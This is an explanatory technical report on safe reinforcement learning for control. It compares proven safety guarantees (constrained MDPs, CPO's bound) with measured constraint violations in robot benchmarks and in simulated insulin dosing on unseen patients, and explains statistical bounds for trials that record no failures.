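# Safety guarantees and measured constraint adherence in safe reinforcement learning for control

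## What a safety guarantee promises and what a measurement shows

Safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning and control engineering, aims to train controllers that perform a task well while keeping quantities such as temperature, distance or blood glucose within limits. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the state of a system, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many runs, or episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the total reward. For a heating system, the state could be the room temperatures, the action a valve position and the reward the energy saved.

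That scheme does not prevent a policy from earning its reward in an unacceptable way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that reaches high data throughput by flying too close to obstacles and a robot that learns fast by crashing repeatedly. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each crash, but must guess how much task performance to give up to avoid one crash, and a poor guess makes the controller either reckless or timid.

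### Cost returns and limits

Much of the field works instead with the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each step of a CMDP yields a reward and, separately, a cost, for instance 1 when a robot is inside a forbidden zone and 0 otherwise. In nearly the notation that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, use, the cost return of a policy π is

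J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · c(s_t, a_t) ],

the expected sum of the costs c over an episode. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less; γ = 1 means no discounting. The designer sets a cost limit d, and the learning problem is to maximise reward among the policies with J_C(π) ≤ d.

Many practical algorithms solve this problem by adding a weighted penalty for cost. They raise the weight while the estimated cost return is above d and lower it while the estimate is below d. Kushwaha and colleagues derive this rule from the Lagrangian, the standard way to turn a constrained problem into one with penalties. When safety and reward conflict, training tends to settle with the cost return close to d, so a small change for the worse is enough to push the policy over the limit.

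### Expected-cost, chance and hard constraints

The condition J_C(π) ≤ d is an expected-cost constraint. It limits the average cost over episodes, so any single episode may exceed d. A chance constraint requires an episode to stay safe from beginning to end with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability. A hard constraint must hold at every time step of every episode. Kushwaha and colleagues give torque limits on robot joints, minimum distances between vehicles, drug doses, grid voltages and vessel pressures as typical cases. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks hard constraints as the strongest level of safety and puts expected costs at the lowest level, with penalty terms, where constraint satisfaction is "encouraged".

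A policy can satisfy one of these forms of constraint and violate another. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and each step outside the limits incurs a cost of 1. In 95% of episodes the policy incurs no cost, and in the other 5% it is outside the limits for 500 steps. The mean cost is 0.05 × 500 = 25, so without discounting the policy exactly meets an expected-cost limit of d = 25. It also satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, but it fails one with δ = 0.01 and fails a hard constraint. A different policy that is outside the limits for 25 steps in every episode has the same mean cost, but its probability of a safe episode is zero.

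Brunke and colleagues apply the probability in a chance constraint to each time step, while *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a joint chance constraint over the whole episode. This report uses the joint definition. If each of 1,000 steps is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the whole episode is safe with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

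An expected-cost constraint can enforce a chance constraint, but it can be much stricter. Wachi and colleagues relate the two using the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number below δ therefore keeps the probability below δ too. But if failures last 500 steps, as in the example, an expected number of 0.05 allows only one bad episode in 10,000, while the chance constraint allows one in 20.

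Discounting weakens the safety guarantee that a cost limit provides. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove that a suitably built cost limit keeps the failure probability to at most δ without discounting, but only to δ times a factor that grows with episode length when costs are discounted. For an episode of 500 steps and γ = 0.99, a common setting, their formula gives a factor of about 30, so a limit meant to cap the failure probability at 1% guarantees only a cap of about 30%. This happens because a violation in the last step counts for less than a hundredth as much as one in the first. In practice, too, CMDP methods often struggle to keep the probability of reaching an unsafe region low, because they act on it only through the average cost, according to *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022).

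### Robust optimisation

All of these quantities depend on the system's dynamics, which nobody knows exactly. Robust optimisation replaces the single assumed model with an uncertainty set, a collection of possible dynamics. It then chooses the best-performing decision among those that satisfy the constraint for every model in the set.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second must stop before an obstacle. Its brakes slow it at somewhere between 5 and 8 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/2a, or 40 metres with the weakest braking and 25 metres with the strongest. The robust decision is to start braking 40 metres from the obstacle, which is safe for every deceleration in the range, however likely each one is.

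Control engineers apply the same idea step by step. In tube-based model predictive control, which Brunke and colleagues describe, the controller uses a nominal model to plan ahead within limits that the designer has tightened. A second feedback loop keeps the true state within a bounded region around the planned path, called the tube, for every disturbance in the set. Since the plan satisfies the tightened limits and the true state stays in the tube, the true state satisfies the original limits. In a CMDP, the set contains transition probabilities. To make the worst case computable, researchers often assume that the set is "rectangular", meaning that the uncertainty at one state is unrelated to the uncertainty at another.

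### Guarantees as conditional statements

The car's full guarantee is that if the speed is at most 20 m/s, the deceleration is at least 5 m/s² and the brakes act at once, the car stops within 40 metres. A guarantee in safe reinforcement learning has the same form. If its assumptions hold, a given quantity stays below a given bound, either with certainty or with a stated probability. Brunke and colleagues point out that a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem.

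Safety guarantees can rest on demanding assumptions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that allow only actions verified by a model-based check. If the model is "conformant" (its predictions cover everything the real system can do) and the system starts in a verified state, the system stays within its safe set until the episode ends. Where no such model exists, they write, the approach does not apply. Mestres and colleagues need no model of the dynamics, but their guarantee is weaker. With high probability, any constraint violation stays within a margin throughout training, provided that the initial policy already meets the constraint, the constraint varies smoothly with the policy's parameters, the updates are small, each update problem has a solution, and each update draws on enough simulated episodes. If the initial policy is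 unsafe but the other conditions hold, the guarantee is only that the violation decays towards that margin. The margin is greater than zero and grows with the bias of the estimates.

Many algorithms come with no safety guarantee. Wachi and colleagues tabulate 18 algorithms that learn by interaction under a constraint on expected cumulative cost, and credit six of them with a safety guarantee. For the stricter constraint, in which one fixed limit must hold at every step with probability 1, they credit all eight algorithms with a guarantee. The difference probably reflects the algorithms' assumptions more than their quality. Ruling out every violation requires prior knowledge of the problem, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists accurate models, corrections that are always feasible, and a tolerance for conservatism as requirements for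 hard safety.

### Where promise and measurement part

A correct proof and an honestly reported measurement can disagree for any of five reasons. The measured constraint may differ from the one in the proof. The real dynamics may lie outside the assumed model. The algorithm that ran may only approximate the one in the analysis. Software, sensing and timing may differ from what the mathematics assumes. Finally, the sample may be too small to show whether the guarantee holds.

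A guarantee and a measurement can use the same symbol d for different constraints, which makes the mismatch easy to overlook. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for policies that a client receives from a vendor as a black box. An episode fails if its total cost exceeds d or if the policy misses the task goal. A policy can meet the expected-cost constraint with J_C(π) = d and still fail about half of its test episodes, if its episode costs scatter evenly around d. The test includes the goal condition because, as GS and colleagues point out, a policy can reach zero violations by ending every episode immediately, without attempting the task.

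Model mismatch is the most familiar cause. On a wet road, the car from the example might brake at only 4 m/s². It would then need 50 metres to stop, so if it started braking 40 metres away, it would reach the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The theorem is still true, but its condition does not hold. A more careful proof would not help, because the uncertainty set comes from data or engineering judgement, and only evidence about the real system can show whether it was wide enough.

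The algorithm researchers run usually differs from the one they analyse. Mestres and colleagues, who are unusually open about this, report that their experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on step size or the number of simulated episodes. They also used standard techniques that introduce bias, such as learned estimates of future cost and repeated optimiser steps on the same data. The theorem allows for bias, but the researchers have no tight value for it, so the margin that would apply to their trained policies is unknown.

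The physical machine can also depart from a guarantee's assumptions. Brunke and colleagues assume direct, possibly noisy, measurements of the robot's state and leave aside estimating that state from sensors. They also note that many classical designs assume continuous time, whereas the implementation samples its measurements and typically holds each command constant until the next sample. In the braking example, a delay of a tenth of a second adds 2 metres to the stopping distance, which is enough to break a bound with no slack. GS and colleagues test for such effects by adding noise to the observations a policy receives and the actions it returns, over a grid of noise levels.

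### How much a clean record can support

Authors often report that a controller ran without a single violation. What that supports depends on the number of trials. Let each of n independent trials fail with the same unknown probability p. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1−p)^n. If p is so large that this chance drops below 5%, a clean record would have been a surprise, and at 95% confidence one can reject that value of p. The largest value that survives solves (1−p)^n = 0.05, which gives the zero-failure bound

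p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without failure | Failure probability still compatible, 95% confidence | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.10% | 0.10% |

Ten clean trials on a robot are compatible with a controller that fails one time in four. Supporting a failure rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials. No finite number of trials can establish a hard constraint, which allows no failures. Trials can only refute it or put an upper limit on how often it is violated.

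The calculation also works when some trials fail. GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which generalises the formula. For k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the failure probability p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%. One failure in 100 trials raises the bound from 3% to 4.7%. A single failure also raises the number of trials needed for the 0.1% claim from 2,995 to about 4,740.

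The same reasoning applies to rates per mile or per operating hour. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by RAND Corporation researchers that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a laboratory. GS and colleagues make their simulated episodes independent by drawing a fresh initial state and fresh noise for each one and resetting everything else. This is harder on hardware, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that robot trials may be correlated through a shared setup, a shared operator or continuous operation. In the extreme case, if an experimenter makes ten runs on each of ten days and the day's calibration alone decides whether they succeed, the 100 runs are only as informative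 as ten. The bound on the failure rate is then 25.9%, not 3%. The bound also applies only to the conditions from which the trials were drawn, so a hundred flights without a failure in still air do not bound the failure rate in wind.

When the sample is small, the average cost may also fall below the limit by chance. In the earlier example, with costs of 0 or 500, there is a 36% chance that twenty episodes include no bad one, and the measured cost return is then zero. Even with 100 episodes, the standard error is about 11 on a true mean of 25.

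When a measured error rate exceeds its proven bound, the data sometimes cannot show whether the small sample or something else is responsible. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) describes a predictor of robot failures with a proven bound on its error rate, tested in 30 hardware trials in each of several settings. In one setting, the measured rate was slightly above the bound. The researchers suggested that the limited number of trials and differences between camera images might explain this. Thirty trials are too few to tell which explanation is right, because the standard error would be about 7 percentage points if the true rate were 20%. The difference matters to a designer because more trials would resolve a sampling problem, but a problem with the images would require a different model or new training data.

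### Conservatism

A method can also keep further from the limit than the real system requires. If the car's brakes deliver 8 m/s², it could start braking at 25 metres, but the robust rule makes it brake 15 metres earlier on every approach. The resulting loss of performance is called conservatism. Verification also causes it. A safety check can verify only some of the safe actions, so it may reject a harmless one, as Krasowski and colleagues note. A designer can also cause conservatism by choosing the limit badly. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a cost limit of zero or below may lead to poor reward.

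Mestres and colleagues find that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety their policies achieve. This looseness alone does not reduce performance, because the bound describes the policy without altering it. They mention that a designer can obtain exact constraint satisfaction, with high probability, by tightening the constraint by the margin in the theorem. If that margin is much larger than the real error, the tightening makes the controller conservative and reduces performance, because the controller avoids a region it could have used safely.

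A record of zero violations is ambiguous even when the sample is large, because both a well-tuned controller and one that hardly moves can produce it. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to report how close the system came to its limit and how much reward it earned at that distance, alongside the same figures for a controller that operates closer to the limit.

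## Constrained Policy Optimization on simulated robots

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) trains a neural network policy under an expected-cost constraint. It is designed to keep the cost return near the limit throughout training, so that partly trained policies are acceptable too. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Constrained Policy Optimization* as the first general-purpose algorithm to guarantee "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". Researchers still use CPO as a baseline, so several groups have measured how well it satisfies its constraints.

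### How one update works

CPO changes the policy in small steps. Before each step, the current policy π_k controls the robot for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm uses the data to estimate advantages. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the expected extra future cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π_k, compared with following π_k from state s onward. The reward advantage is the same quantity for rewards.

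The new policy should have the highest possible average reward advantage, subject to two conditions. Its predicted cost return must not exceed the limit:

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1−γ) ≤ d,

where the states come from the current policy and the actions from the new one. The new policy must also stay inside a trust region around the current one. Its average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the current policy, a measure of how much the action probabilities differ, may be at most η. (Achiam and colleagues write δ for this number, a letter that already stands for the failure probability.) For a policy that draws one motor command from a normal distribution of fixed spread, a divergence of 0.01 means that the average command has moved by about a seventh of the standard deviation.

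The trust region is necessary because the prediction uses the states that the old policy visited. A robot that has learned to run faster may reach a boundary it never came near under the old policy, and the old data contain nothing about the cost there. If the new policy is similar to the old one, it visits similar states and the prediction error stays small.

A network with thousands of parameters makes this problem impractical to solve exactly, so CPO solves a simpler version. Let x be the change in the parameters, g and b the gradients of the reward objective and the cost, H a matrix that describes how the divergence grows with x, and c = J_C(π_k) − d the current excess over the limit. CPO then maximises gᵀx subject to

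c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ η.

The first condition is the linearised cost constraint. If the limit is 25 and the current cost return is 23, the step may add up to 2 to the predicted cost. If the current cost return is 30, the step must remove 5. Inside the trust region, the linear model allows a reduction of at most √(2η·bᵀH⁻¹b). If this maximum is 3, no step satisfies both conditions, and CPO takes a recovery step that ignores the reward and reduces the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows. If the prediction is right, the cost return falls to 27. The next update then has to remove only 2 and can also try to improve the reward.

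Finally, a line search shortens the step, if necessary, until the estimates from the batch satisfy the constraints.

### The bound on the next policy's cost

Achiam and colleagues prove that if π_{k+1} solves the original problem, before any linearisation, then

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2η) · γ · ε_C / (1−γ)².

Here ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the cost advantage A_C averaged over the new policy's actions.

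The proof starts from the predicted cost return, which is at most d by construction. The remaining error arises because the new policy changes which states the robot visits. One factor of 1/(1−γ) appears because a changed action affects all later states, and the other because costs add up over the episode. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which turns a limit on the KL divergence into a limit on the difference between action probabilities. The excess does not accumulate across updates, because the bound for each update starts again from d.

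With η = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the second term is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, the bound excludes no policy, because even one that violates the constraint at every step has a discounted total cost of at most 1/(1−0.99) = 100.

The original experiments used γ = 0.995 and η = 0.01, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. With the same ε_C, the bound allows an excess of about 563, which is more than the largest possible total of 200. Reducing the excess to 10 with ε_C fixed would require an η of about 0.000003. Smaller steps usually reduce ε_C as well. If it shrinks in proportion to √η, an η of about 0.0002 would be enough, about 56 times smaller than the value in the experiments. The true ε_C cannot be determined from the data because it is a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never visited.

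Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that keeps every policy within the cost limit d if the first policy is. It adds a penalty to the predicted cost for diverging from the current policy. When γ is close to 1, this penalty is so steep that the steps become too small to be practical. CPO therefore replaces it with the trust region, which allows larger steps but can also let a policy exceed the limit.

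### What the implementation approximates

The program that trained the robots departs from the theorem in several ways:

- It estimates the cost return, the gradients and H from a finite batch of episodes.
- It estimates advantages with learned value networks, which can be biased. For the ant and humanoid robots, one setting of the estimator greatly overstated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps, so Achiam and colleagues changed it.
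- It replaces the objective and the cost with linear functions and the KL divergence with a quadratic one.
- It computes H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b approximately, by the conjugate gradient method, because inverting H would be too expensive.

The theorem also assumes that some policy in the trust region satisfies the predicted constraint. When none does, CPO takes a recovery step, and the bound does not cover the resulting policy.

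Achiam and colleagues compensate for these errors by adding a margin, which they call cost shaping, but no theorem establishes how large it must be. A separate network predicts the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and CPO constrains the sum of the actual cost and this prediction.

### The original experiments

In the Circle task, a simulated robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a band narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. The cost limits permitted some violations by design; for the point mass in Gather, a limit of 0.1 allowed about one bomb in every ten episodes.

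Averaged over five or ten training runs, CPO's cost return moved almost directly to the limit and stayed around it. Most published curves show the shaped cost because the algorithm constrains that cost. In a separate comparison of the actual cost, CPO came close to the limit without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining excess. Curves averaged over runs don't show how many individual policies exceeded the limit.

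Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method, whose penalty weight ν follows the rule

ν_{k+1} = max(0, ν_k + α·(J_C(π_k) − d)).

The Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty weight ν slowly. At the paper's learning rate of α = 0.01, a cost return 10 above the limit raises ν by 0.1 per update. If the right weight is 5 and ν starts at zero, the policy exceeds the limit for about 50 updates. In the ant's Circle task, the Lagrangian method roughly met the constraint until around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost jumped. A starting weight of 1,000 prevented violations for the point mass but could greatly reduce its reward. In theory, too, only the policy at the end of Lagrangian training satisfies the constraint. CPO avoids the delay by computing its weight afresh at every update.

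### Safety Gym and the comparison with Lagrangian methods

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced a harder set of simulated tasks for measuring how well agents satisfy constraints during training. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei used it to compare several algorithms and proposed the CMDP approach as the standard for research on safe exploration. Achiam, the first author of CPO, helped build the benchmark, which revealed CPO's limits.

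A Safety Gym robot must reach a series of goals, push a box or press buttons while avoiding hazardous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. Entering a hazard or touching an obstacle incurs a cost. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that most benchmarks report the return and cost of the final policy. Another measure, proposed with Safety Gym, is the average cost over all of training. The final and average costs can differ widely. A run with a cost of 100 per episode in the first half of training and 20 in the second ends below a limit of 25 but averages 60.

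In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the benchmark. They also tested OpenAI's original programs alongside two other implementations, their own SafePO and a library called RL-Safety-Algorithms, with a cost limit of 25. The Lagrangian methods included TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines the adjustable penalty weight with a trust region like CPO's. The table gives the cost per episode as a multiple of the limit, so values above 1 are violations.

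| Task | CPO, OpenAI | CPO, SafePO | CPO, RL-Safety-Algorithms | TRPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI | TRPO-Lagrangian, SafePO | TRPO-Lagrangian, RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 3.65 | 1.75 | 3.30 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.63 |
| Car, goals | 2.49 | 1.63 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Point, buttons | 3.01 | 1.61 | 3.25 | 0.92 | 1.29 | 0.87 |
| Point, goals | 1.99 | 1.10 | 2.05 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

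CPO exceeded the limit in all twelve cases, while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in four, by at most 29%. In OpenAI's implementation, CPO's cost was between 50 and 91 per episode against a limit of 25. CPO's results also depended heavily on the implementation. On the car's goal task, it exceeded the limit by 25% with one library and by 149% with another.

TRPO-Lagrangian adhered to the constraints better than CPO, but with OpenAI's programs it earned less reward on all four tasks. On the car's button task it earned only 2% of what an unconstrained algorithm earned, which suggests that the robot stayed safe by hardly doing the task.

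Over more tasks, the advantage of Lagrangian methods is less clear. In SafePO's results for 20 navigation tasks, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each exceeded the limit in 12. PPO-Lagrangian, which limits its updates by clipping changes in action probabilities, exceeded it in six. CPO met the constraint in all six further tasks, in which a robot runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. Ji and colleagues link the difference to randomness, which is much greater in the navigation tasks. They also found that PPO-Lagrangian swung further above and below the limit than CPO did during training, so a Lagrangian method can pass through many unsafe policies and still have a good final average.

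Averaging over tasks can also hide violations. TRPO-Lagrangian's mean cost over the six speed-limit tasks was 0.98 times the limit, but its cost on the humanoid task was 2.38 times the limit.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, attribute some of the instability near the limit to penalties that begin only after the policy has crossed it. Their algorithm, IP3O, gives the policy a small bonus, capped by a parameter α, for staying below the limit. The bonus changes smoothly into a penalty above the limit. With α at 0.5 or 1, IP3O had the lowest violations overall on the speed-limit tasks and on a third benchmark, Bullet Safety Gym. On the navigation tasks, they set α to 0.1, and the policies earned much more reward on the goal tasks but frequently exceeded the limit. Their theorems do not establish which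 α is safe enough. One bounds the error in optimality, and another holds only if the penalty weight is at least as large as an ideal value that is unknown before training.

### Counting safe policies and safe episodes

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the share of policies that met the constraint during training. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, adds a term to the linear cost prediction that grows with the square of the step. If the cost varies smoothly and the step parameter is small enough, the sum does not underestimate the cost. They prove that, with enough episodes per update, the next policy is safe with probability at least 1−2δ, as long as the current one is safe or not too far over the limit.

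Constrained Policy Optimization was tested on two simple simulated robots that had to reach a target among five obstacles. The first could move in any direction, and the second had to steer. The table shows the share of safe policies over five training runs.

| Algorithm | Free-moving robot | Steered robot |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, starting weight 0 | 26.68% | 2.17% |
| Lagrangian, starting weight 4 | 85.37% | 83.28% |
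| CPO | 99.88% | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | 99.83% |

These figures support CPO's central idea, since checking the predicted cost at every update kept far more of the intermediate policies within the limit than a slowly changing penalty did. The gap between CPO and RL-SGF is tiny. For the free-moving robot, with 1,500 updates in each of five runs, it is about nine unsafe policies against three, and successive policies in a run are not independent. Mestres and colleagues also ran a simplified CPO that replaced H with the identity matrix, so the result gives little evidence about how the standard version would perform on harder robots.

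A policy counts as "safe" here if its estimated expected cost is within the limit, but it may still collide. Without discounting, meeting the limit guarantees a collision-free episode with probability at least 1 − βT, where T = 50 is the time horizon and β is a design parameter. This bound is 50% for the free-moving robot, where β was 0.01. For the steered robot, β was 0.05, which makes the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing. The 99.88% does not measure the real collision rates, which may have been much lower than these bounds allow.

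Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (*SB-TRPO*, 2025) measured the share of episodes without any violation. They argue that a positive cost limit makes no sense when a single violation is catastrophic, so they set the limit to zero for every algorithm that uses one. Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, has no recovery step. Each update must achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region (75% in the main experiments) and can use the remaining freedom to increase reward. The table compares SB-TRPO with CPO on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with results averaged over five training runs.

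| Task | CPO: safe episodes | CPO: reward | SB-TRPO: safe episodes | SB-TRPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 99% | 0.96 | 99% | 7.5 |
| Point, pushing | 77% | −1.6 | 79% | 0.43 |
| Car, pushing | 93% | −1.4 | 71% | 0.53 |
| Point, goals | 86% | −1.5 | 68% | 2.4 |
| Car, goals | 82% | −0.89 | 66% | 2.1 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 100% | 880 | 100% | 860 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 99% | −3.8 | 98% | 49 |

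CPO was fairly safe on most tasks, but its reward was negative on five of the seven. In the goal tasks, a robot gets a negative reward for moving away from the goal. SB-TRPO performed the tasks better, but on three of them it was clearly less safe than CPO and violated constraints in about a third of episodes.

Wagner and colleagues trace CPO's low reward to the recovery step. With a cost limit of zero, almost any policy that still makes mistakes is over the limit, so CPO's updates keep reducing cost rather than increasing reward. On the car's circle task, most updates did nothing to increase reward or worked against it. Wagner and colleagues also construct a small example in which the agent can earn reward only by entering a risky state and choosing the harmless action there. The recovery step lowers the cost by making the agent less likely to enter that state, and later updates never reverse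 this, so CPO fails to find a policy that is both safe and rewarding.

In the same experiment, CPO's mean cost on the car's goal task was 13, which would have met the customary benchmark limit of 25. But 18% of episodes had a violation, and the mean cost of those episodes must have been about 72.

### Whether the measurements contradict the guarantee

The share of violation-free episodes is arguably an unfair measure of CPO, which was designed to bound the excess over the constraint limit after each update, not to prevent every violation. Achiam and colleagues write of "near-constraint satisfaction" in the abstract, and they say in their discussion of the results that the policies satisfied the constraints approximately. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they claim without qualification that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". That is true of the stricter update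 they found impractical, but not of the algorithm they ran.

The reply does not apply to the Safety-Gymnasium results, where CPO exceeded the expected-cost limit itself by up to 265%. These results still do not refute the theorem. The programs only approximate the theorem's update, and at typical settings the bound would allow a much larger excess. The benchmark also adds up an episode's costs without discounting, while the theorem concerns the discounted total. A cost of 91 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted total of about 9 at γ = 0.99, well below a limit of 25.

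Under this defence, the theorem still holds but has little practical use at these settings. Where CPO kept to its limit, as in the speed-limit tasks, it probably did so because its local cost predictions were accurate, which a designer can find out only by testing. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates hold back all the algorithms they tried on the harder tasks, and they recommend adding separate safeguards when a trained policy is deployed.

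## Glucose control on patients not seen in training

The benchmarks for CPO test a policy in the same simulated environment it was trained in, but an insulin controller has to work on patients who differ from those in its training data. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measures how eight algorithms, including CPO, perform on patients not seen in training. Any guarantee these algorithms have applies only to the system they were trained on, so a failure on a new patient would not contradict it.

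### The simulator and its virtual patients

Insulin lowers blood glucose and carbohydrates raise it, both with a delay. A second dose of insulin taken before the first has finished acting can therefore push glucose too low (hypoglycaemia), which is more acutely dangerous than glucose that is too high (hyperglycaemia).

Kwon and colleagues built their simulator on the UVA/Padova family of models, differential equations that track food in the gut, glucose in blood and tissue, and insulin. It has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. In type 1 the simulated body makes no insulin, and in type 2 it makes some but responds to it weakly. The patients differ in traits such as insulin sensitivity and absorption rate, which the policy cannot observe.

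Every five minutes the policy receives 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, the amount of insulin still active and the time until the next scheduled meal. It then recommends a meal size and a bolus (a single dose of insulin). If the patient has a pump, background insulin runs at a preset rate. The simulator also applies fixed safety rules, so even a policy without a shield has some protection. For example, the simulator rejects a bolus if the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL or the last bolus was less than an hour ago, and it allows at most eight boluses a day.

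Besides CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, the study covers five CMDP algorithms. RCPO uses an adjustable penalty, as the two Lagrangian methods do, and FOCOPS, like CPO, solves a constrained problem at each update. PCPO and CUP correct each update by projecting it back towards the constraint, and CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost.

For each algorithm, Kwon and colleagues trained nine policies, one for every combination of age group and diabetes type. They trained each policy on a single patient, number 01 in its age group, because data from real patients are scarce. Training lasted five million steps, in one-day episodes. They then ran the policies for seven simulated days on patients 02 to 10, without further learning, and averaged the results over three training runs.

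### What the algorithms constrained and what the study measured

The cost at each step grows as glucose moves below 70 or above 180 mg/dL, and grows faster below 54 or above 250. It also includes terms for glucose that is falling quickly or that is rising when already high. The cost limit for a training episode was 100, an average of about 0.35 per step at 288 steps a day.

A patient can satisfy that limit without ever being in the healthy glucose range. By the published formula, a patient whose glucose stays at 64 mg/dL all day incurs a cost of 0.35 × 3 × (70 − 64)/20 = 0.315 per step, or 91 in total. One whose glucose stays at 229 mg/dL incurs about 99 in total.

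Kwon and colleagues report clinical measures instead of this cost. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is the average over time of

r = 10 · f(G)², where f(G) = 1.509 · ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

and G is glucose in mg/dL. The index is close to zero at 112 mg/dL and reaches about 7.8 at both 70 and 180. Outside the range it rises much faster on the low side. A glucose of 50, which is 20 below the range, scores about the same as one of 250, which is 70 above it.

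These measures are easier to interpret clinically than the training cost, and Kwon and colleagues found that policies with lower costs tended to have lower risk indices. However, this correlation does not show which policies kept their cost below 100. The main results therefore show how much glucose control worsened on new patients, but not whether the policies broke the expected-cost constraint they were trained under.

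### The safety generalisation gap

Kwon and colleagues call the loss of safety on new patients a safety generalisation gap. The table gives their results without the predictive shield.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
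| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range on patients not seen in training. For CPO, that is about two and a half more hours a day outside the range. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. All seven policies met both requirements on their training patients but neither on the unseen ones. PCPO failed in training, so its small improvement on unseen patients does not show whether it generalises.

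The algorithms' ranking also had little practical importance. The seven algorithms enforce the limit differently, yet they finished within four points of each other on unseen patients. A better optimiser for the training patient would probably not have closed the gap between that patient and unseen ones, because the training data did not show how other patients respond.

The length of the test episodes complicates the comparison. In their conference slides, Kwon and colleagues list the new patients and the change from one-day to seven-day episodes as two separate tests of generalisation. If the figures for the training patients came from one-day episodes, the gap would mix both effects. But they mention in an appendix that they also evaluated the training patients over seven days. If the table above uses those seven-day results, episode length cannot explain the gap, but the effect of running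 for a week instead of a day remains unknown because the table has no one-day results.

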